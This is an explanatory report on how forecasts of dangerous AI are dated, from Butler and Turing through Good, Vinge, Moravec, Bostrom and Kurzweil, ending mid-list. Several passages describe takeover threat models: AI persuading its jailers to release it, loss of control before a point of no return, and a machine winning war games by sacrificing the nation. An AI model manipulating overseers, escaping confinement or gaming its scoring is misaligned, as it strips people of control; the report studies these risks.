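# When AI risks are expected to become serious and visible: estimates from the 1950s to 2026

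## What does a timeline for AI risk put a date on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work people do with their minds. Since the 1950s, researchers and outsiders have tried to estimate when such machines will become capable enough to endanger large numbers of people, either because someone turns them into weapons or because humans lose control of them. Researchers call these estimates *timelines*. A timeline should state a specific event and give probabilities for a range of dates when it might happen. "AI will be dangerous by 2030" is vague about the event and gives only one year, though the person making the claim almost certainly considers many years possible.

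In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted three people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning a burst of progress in which AI speeds up AI research. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

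Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra made three different claims, though a hurried reader could take them all as predictions of doom in 2027. Kokotajlo dated a process inside AI companies. Christiano described a public catastrophe, and a "reasonable chance" of one may be well under half. Cotra described where some of the evidence leads if extended without correction. Any one of these claims could turn out right even if the other two are wrong.

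### Reading a spread of dates

Suppose someone asks an invented forecaster when a certain AI system will first exist, and she divides 100 percentage points among the years.

| Period | Chance that the system arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2032 | 15% | 70% |
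| 2033–2040 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | – |

Her most likely single year, the *mode*, is 2028, though she gives the system only a 20% chance of arriving that year. Her *median forecast*, the date by which she thinks the system is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, when her running total passes 50%. Her 90% date is the end of 2040. All three dates accurately describe the same belief, even though they span twelve years.

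This lopsided shape is typical because a technology cannot arrive before today but can be decades late. The AI Futures Project adds that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years, so a delay spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years. The long right tail usually makes the median later than the mode. If a newspaper reported the forecaster's mode of 2028 in spring and her median of 2030 in autumn, she would seem to have pushed back her forecast, although she had not changed it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to similar press comparisons made after *AI 2027*, a scenario whose modal year many readers mistook for its median.

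### Five events under one name

Picking the right statistic does not help if people have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts six things people mean by a timeline, from the first system with a given capability to the death of everyone on Earth. Five events are worth distinguishing when studying risk: a system with a given capability exists; grave harm becomes likely; the point of no return passes; harm happens in public view; and the public and governments act.

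**A system exists.** Forecasters date this most often, since a capability is easier to specify than a catastrophe. But they specify very different machines, which would arrive at different dates. Surveys of AI researchers ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which in recent surveys means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition requires only a system that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. In a 2016 review of the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to make the older wording precise. He specified a machine that matches the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that someone worried about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost.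 Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will match a worker at the 90th percentile at any price.

*Superintelligence* is a higher bar, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses almost the same definition. The *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) milestone is narrower. It is reached when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its "automated coder" milestone similarly, as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software work. These definitions don't depend on a test that systems might pass without being very useful. Their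 weakness is that no company has to make the choice, so outsiders may never see that the milestone has been reached.

Forecasters care about the SAR because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. If this process works well, superintelligence could follow an SAR quickly. Mowshowitz concedes that the process has no single starting moment, but he thinks it is still useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun, with humans less and less involved and each advance speeding up the next. AI systems already write code and help design experiments for their successors, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that can automate all or nearly all of the research.

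An AI system can also exist for years before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across manufacturing, although ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The blog essay *My AI Opinions* calls one version of this lag the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

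**Grave harm becomes likely.** This report calls a risk *serious* when grave harm is likely enough to matter, which can happen well before any of the general milestones. Sarma and colleagues point to cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as fields where a system short of general intelligence might pose significant risks. Muehlhauser's definition raises a similar worry. By the time a machine reaches human level in the last occupation on the list, it will probably be vastly superhuman in many of the others, and the dangerous skills may not come last. Seriousness is a level of probability, so it can't be observed directly. Two people with identical views of the technology can date it years apart because one starts to worry at a 1% yearly chance of disaster and the other at 10%.

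**The point of no return passes.** After this point, human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that this is the date to plan around, and that it may come years before any machine visibly governs anything. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. In another, modest AI systems earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. His last example requires only AI that is good at persuasion, which damages public reasoning so badly that no government will take the danger seriously. He allows that humans may lose control gradually over years, and that this may already have begun.

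This point is reasonable to care about but awkward to forecast, because the world could pass it without anyone knowing. It may never be clear how accurate a prediction was.

**Harm happens in public view.** A risk is *visible* once it has caused harm or near-harm that people can see. A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could change minds, whether or not it does.

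**The public and governments act.** In this report, a risk counts as *noticed* only once they do something about it. Headlines and polls showing public worry are not enough.

### Serious and noticed

The question of when AI risks will become *salient* can mean when they will become serious or when people will notice them, and either could happen first.

Danger can grow before people pay attention to it when the quantity behind it starts from a *low baseline* but has a short *doubling time*. People may not notice the growth while the quantity is still a tiny share of what matters. Researchers track one such quantity, the *time horizon* of an AI model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

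Economic statistics may not give warning either. In his December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily precede any jump in world economic growth, because new capabilities appear first in very expensive systems. A system that costs a million dollars a day is useless for replacing ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to steer a political faction. He cites European colonial power as a precedent. Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he grants that the point of no return could also come years *after* growth accelerates. The argument does establish that the two dates have different causes and need not coincide.

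The public can also pay attention to a risk before it becomes serious. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, drew public attention. Security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that humans had largely directed, according to Sarma and colleagues. When the public acts before a risk is serious, it may be overreacting, or its action may prevent the risk from becoming serious.

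### One forecaster, five years

If the system in the table above is an SAR, the same invented forecaster might give the following answers about the other events.

| Event | Her forecast | A headline it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm becomes likely | 2029: median date for the risk of an AI mass-casualty disaster to pass 1% a year | "AI a mortal danger by 2029" |
| An SAR exists | 2030: median | "AI to replace its own makers in 2030" |
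| Harm happens in public view | 2031: median for a first disaster with many deaths | "First AI catastrophe due in 2031" |
| The point of no return passes | 2033, if it passes at all, which she thinks 35% likely | "Humanity has until 2033" |
| Governments act | 2034: median for binding limits on AI development | "No brakes on AI before 2034" |

An editor could print any of these five as "her prediction", and a reader who saw them all would assume that she kept changing her mind. The date for the point of no return would be the most misleading. She sees only a 35% chance that this point will ever pass, so she has no median date for it in the ordinary sense, which would require the chance to reach 50%. The year 2033 is her median only among the futures in which it does pass, and an editor who printed the year alone would leave that out. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not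 has the same problem, and would be clearer giving the chance that it happens by a particular date.

The events also affect one another. If a warning shot came in 2028, governments might act in 2029, and her 35% estimate would fall. Her most alarming belief, which none of the headlines mentions, is that in the futures where control is lost, binding limits typically arrive a year too late.

Real coverage also substitutes one event for another. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'* described a revised model that gave dates for automated coding and superintelligence. The article itself noted that the model gave no date for AI domination of mankind. Specialists make similar substitutions. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018, it took the November 2020 entry from his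 remark about the point of no return, and the November 2023 entry from his estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. He may have thought of these events as close together, but his own essays give the best reasons for treating them separately.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated assumption holds. In a survey that Muehlhauser reports, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. If a war had halted research for twenty years, those answers would have gone untested.

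The condition that matters most for AI risk is the absence of a deliberate slowdown. Suppose the invented forecaster's 55% chance of an SAR by the end of 2030 assumes that nobody slows development on purpose. Suppose she also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, and would give the SAR only a 15% chance by that date if one happened. Her overall probability is then

0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.43.

She can hold both the 55% and the 43% estimates without contradiction, because her overall median has moved past 2030 while her view of the technology hasn't changed.

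Suppose the slowdown happens and 2030 ends without an SAR. This does not refute her 55%, because that estimate assumed no slowdown. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that he will lose his leg within a year without treatment was not wrong if the patient takes the treatment and keeps the leg. The slowdown does bear on her 30%, which was a forecast of what people would do.

Forecasters can abuse this protection if they don't say beforehand what counts as a slowdown. A two-week pause at one company and a treaty that caps development everywhere could both count, so a forecaster could excuse almost any miss. This is already a practical concern. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, but added that the AI companies could stop or be stopped. By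 early December, he reports in *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published a second essay urging the industry to pace its most advanced work.

Conditional forecasts can also help governments evaluate policies. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. Two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, would show how much difference the forecaster expects it to make.

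## When did early writers, from Turing to Vinge, expect machines to become dangerous?

People wrote about machines taking control for most of a century before anyone tried to estimate when it would happen. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter from Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who signed himself "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people who kept choosing the more useful machine were doing for machines what natural selection does for animals. He thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines ruled the world, but he gave no year and wrote only of "the course of ages".

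Butler thought the machines would probably treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to build and repair them. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that any objection that this was impossible proved humans were already enslaved. The letter is at least half a joke, but this argument is an early version of the idea of a point of no return. Butler developed the idea further in his novel *Erewhon*, which later writers on the subject knew well.

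Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose theoretical work underlies the digital computer, discussed thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program. He assumed that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected them to outstrip human abilities soon after they got started, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, but he did not say when.

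Turing came closer to giving a date in another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He called the danger of being surpassed by machines remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. A limit of around 2950 is little use for planning, but few of his successors put any date on the danger itself.

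Turing's better-known date, the year 2000, is for a capability that would not necessarily make machines dangerous. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play a question-and-answer game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists this as a forecast that computers would answer questions indistinguishably from humans, which is a much stronger claim.

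Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought some of the danger already existed. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer" as machines became more capable, but he did not estimate how near it was. His argument did not require machines to be smarter than people, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time.

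Wiener worried about speed, because people have to understand what a machine is doing before they can correct it, and by then the damage may be done. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The same failure could happen in a nuclear war. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would use war games, and if they chose poor scoring rules, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival.

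Wiener's modest evidence was that checkers programs that learned from experience could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Some of his friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make such a prediction because he was no chess expert. If he was right about speed, even quite simple machines could pose a serious risk, and people might not see it until it was too late.

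### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument that most later forecasts of superintelligence rely on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
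2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.
4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first two steps support the claim that the machine could design a better one, but they don't guarantee an explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so progress could slow even as the designers got smarter. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen and did not discuss this possibility. The philosopher David Chalmers, who credits Good with the basic argument, states the missing premise in *The Singularity*: gains in intelligence must bring proportionate gains in the ability to design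 intelligent systems.

The argument also leaves open whether anyone would build the first machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, said on television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

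Good then gave his date. It was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He had several reasons for thinking this possible, although none of them produces a year:

- **Money.** At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole human brain. He expected funders to offer only about £100 million, and perhaps not even that until the machine existed.
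- **Early successes.** By about 1980, he expected people working closely with computers to achieve enough to attract large grants.
- **Hardware.** He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by then, and thought them likely to become about a million times faster than the brain.
- **Design.** Speed might not be enough, because the brain's billions of neurons work in parallel. He therefore expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters for connections.

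Good described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer", and he revised them. Muehlhauser collected Good's other estimates in a second 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, this one on past predictions.

| Year | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5: about 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
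| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before the century ended |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1959 estimate is conditional on someone building the machine within a hundred years. Good thought this more likely than not, but not certain, so his overall median must have been later than 1979. The 1965 estimate is only an outer limit, so his best guess could still have been 1978. The 1970 estimate is a real delay, because Good now expected the machine in 24 years, whereas in 1962 he had expected it in 16.

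All four dates are for capability and the explosion that Good thought would follow from it. He also warned that the human race might become redundant, and said that the machine's value would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. In 1965, though, he was more worried about getting the machine too late, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, writing about himself in 1998, had come to suspect that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

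### Short dates that carried no warning

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, gave dates at least as early as Good's. In a 1957 talk Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics accepted as beautiful. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Simon's 1960 prediction, which people usually quote alone, was part of a fairly calm forecast about employment. Muehlhauser went back to the text and found that Simon was discussing how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their relative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Inside organizations, they would do somewhat less of the daily work and more maintenance of the system that did it.

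Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both statements are about capability, and in neither did he present the date as a deadline for avoiding harm.

The most dramatic prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky vehemently denied having said this. The article is unreliable in other ways, misspelling the name of the robot it is about and calling Turing "Ronald". Darrach wrote that other researchers commonly said they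 would need 15 years, and that they all agreed such a machine could wipe out war and poverty.

These quotations give a distorted picture of what the field believed, because most researchers never published a date. Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics may have had less reason to write one down. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was an exception. In 1963 he asked what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over, and answered that this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

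In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that a study group working on the US Air Force's research needs thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking "of military significance". This was still an estimate of when machines would gain a capability, though one that could matter in a war. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, for a period that might last 10 years or 500.

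### The first poll on takeover

The earliest known expert survey covered both the date and the danger. In his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, a leading machine intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, dates the poll to 1972 on its *Michie Survey* page and says it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself.

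The first question was when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% answered within 20 years (by 1992), another 32% answered 20 to 50 years (by 2022), and 42% thought it would take longer than 50 years. The median respondent chose the middle period, but nobody asked respondents how confident they were.

Respondents also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" by machines. According to AI Impacts, they split roughly evenly between calling the risk negligible and calling it substantial, while far fewer called it overwhelming. This was a lot of concern given what machines could do at the time. One robot that Michie describes could assemble a water pump by touch from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. His own laboratory had programs that stacked rings on pegs.

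The poll does not show when respondents expected machines to become dangerous. "Substantial" could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another, and the answers about takeover didn't include years. The totals also don't show whether the people who expected intelligent machines soonest were the most worried.

In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from the field and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. They decided that it was too early to act and put the problem off until the technology was more capable. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous, and that the participants were partly protecting their funding. The poll gives some support to that criticism, because if more than a quarter of specialists expected adult-level machines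 within twenty years, it was at least reasonable to ask how long preparation would take.

The field soon became more cautious about dates. John McCarthy, another of its founders, said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years" and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". According to Muehlhauser, the main collection of old forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both men based their dates on projected growth in computing power.

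### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined that kind of projection with Good's explosion. In 1983 he wrote in *Omni* magazine that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the change to a singularity, the center of a black hole, because nobody could see past it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

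Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users could "wake up" as a single intelligence. People could become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough.

Vinge also thought that improving people with computers would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer too, but decided he couldn't promise that. He noted that people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

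The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the "amazingly steady curve" that hardware improvement had followed for decades. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can never be proved wrong if people keep repeating it, so Vinge named fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

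This was an improvement, since either end of the window could turn out wrong. But he didn't say how surprised he would be, so a reader can't tell whether he put the chance of missing the window at 20% or 2%.

Vinge's evidence on hardware was also less settled than a steady curve suggests, because researchers disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. At a 1992 workshop he described, most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Some thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case those computers might be ten billion times too weak.

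This range conflicts somewhat with his dates. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If computers matched the brain only in 2032, a thinking machine would arrive after his 2030 limit. His window fits better if the hardware arrives early, or if people linked to computers reach superhuman intelligence before machines do.

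He also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If the brain turned out to be too complex, or if critics such as the philosopher John Searle were right that machines cannot think, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Engineers would have very powerful computers but no way to automate the increasingly difficult work of designing better ones, and machines would never come to think. People would probably remember the period as a golden age.

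### What people would notice

Vinge gave more thought than Good had to how the approach of superhuman intelligence would look from outside. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press at first, because computers would still be much weaker than brains. Later signs would include automation taking over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, and new ideas spreading faster. When he began writing, ideas had seemed to take decades to enter the culture, and now they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Science-fiction writers had felt the change early, when they found they could no longer imagine even the fairly near future.

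Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace, but he thought the event might still come as a great surprise. He expected it to move faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the trigger might surprise even the people responsible. He imagined a researcher protesting that all the previous models had been "catatonic" and that the team was "just tweaking some parameters".

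Vinge wrote that the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first, even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the result. He also rejected the idea that a superhuman machine could be kept locked up, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually persuade them to let him out.

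Vinge's dates are for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but he thought harm and the point of no return could follow within months or even days. He thought human extinction was possible, and that other outcomes might be worse. Someone could accept his dates and still expect the danger much later if they doubted that the intelligence explosion would be so fast, or that attempts to confine the machines would fail.

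### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a major computer company, brought these worries to a much wider readership with his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Drawing on Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he wrote that by 2030 computers were likely to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That seemed to him enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and he saw only a small step from there to robots that could copy themselves.

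Joy was equally worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that small groups could misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. He argued that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Bill Joy's 2030 date, like Vinge's, is for when machines would become capable enough to be dangerous. He gave no year for the harm itself, but he cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. His essay set off a long public argument, but governments did not give up the research it warned about.

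## How has computing power been turned into a date?

Vinge took his window of years from the steady improvement of hardware, but he did not show a calculation. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ajeya Cotra did. They estimated how much computing a mind needs, projected how much computing people would be able to buy in later years, and took the year when the amount for sale would reach the amount needed. If computing power doubles at a steady rate, the sum is short:

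years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available now)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. A machine that is eight times too weak needs three doublings, which would take six years if computing power doubles every two years.

The method is attractive because the price of computing has a long and fairly regular record. Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy noted that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than what kind of computer will do it. The resulting dates are all for when AI might have a capability, or only for when the hardware for it might exist. They help estimate when AI risk might become serious, but not when people will notice it.

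### Moravec's retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was working on computer vision, and his computer was far too slow for real-time three-dimensional vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled trying to measure the shortfall by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. He estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion (10¹²) operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do.

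For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists knew what it did and robot programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a revised version:

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and picks out edges and motion.
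2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

In 1988, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

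The third step is the weakest, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina. The estimate also works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed instead that very efficient programs would copy what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second when choosing moves, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for his estimate.

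He then had to decide how much the computer could cost. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He therefore based his date on when a $1,000 computer would reach the target. Computer performance was then doubling about once a year, so he expected this to happen before 2030.

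Moravec's dates slipped mainly because the money didn't come. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon program could build a trillion-operation machine in about ten years. By the end of the decade he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In 1988 he gave up on special funding and predicted a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later his estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times higher and his budget was ten times lower. He now needed a hundred times more computing per dollar, but his date hardly moved because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

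### One calculation in full

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom based his estimate on the best supercomputers, whatever they cost. The fastest in December 1997 did 1.5 trillion operations per second. He relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, which people often extend to computing power in general. He allowed for a doubling time of 12 or 18 months.

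With Moravec's figure for the brain, the calculation is

10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 67, and log₂ 67 ≈ 6.1 doublings.

With one doubling a year, the wait is 6.1 years, ending around the start of 2004. With one doubling every 18 months, it is 9.1 years, ending in early 2007.

Bostrom also made a much higher estimate by counting every signal in the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷, about a thousand times Moravec's figure. He thought the true number could not be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together and repeat the same message.

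| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed from 1997 | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom's own dates are up to two years later than the bare arithmetic gives. Either way, a thousandfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds ten doublings, which delays the date by 10 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. The method's great strength is that the date moves so little, even though nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of a thousand.

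An error in the doubling time can shift the date more, because it affects the whole wait. If computing power doubled only every 24 months, the higher estimate would give 2029 or 2030 instead of 2014. Bostrom would not rely on Moore's law for more than about fifteen years ahead.

The assumed budget changes the date, as the brain estimate does. Bostrom and Moravec both put the brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second, but Bostrom's earliest date was 2004 and Moravec's was in the 2020s. Bostrom assumed a $20 million computer and Moravec a $1,000 one. For the same computing power to become that much cheaper, its price must fall 20,000-fold. That takes just over 14 halvings, or about 14 to 21 years if the price halves every 12 to 18 months, which accounts for most of the gap.

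### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil argued that computer speed per unit of cost was doubling at ever shorter intervals. In Scientific American, he wrote that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was now doubling every year. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match one human brain by 2020 and all human brains by 2050.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, between Bostrom's two figures. He expected that much computing to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. For the price to fall 100,000-fold in 14 years, it would have to halve about every ten months, so he expected even faster progress than the yearly doubling he had already reported.

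The book is better known for two other dates, 2029 and 2045, which readers often confuse. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quoted Kurzweil explaining the difference. He expected a machine to pass a valid Turing test, and so reach human-level intelligence, by 2029, and the singularity to follow by 2045, when people would multiply their intelligence a billion times by merging with machines.

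The billion comes from a calculation about the whole world's computers. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed it:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. People will by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines. The new machines of a single year will therefore do at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
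3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by itself.

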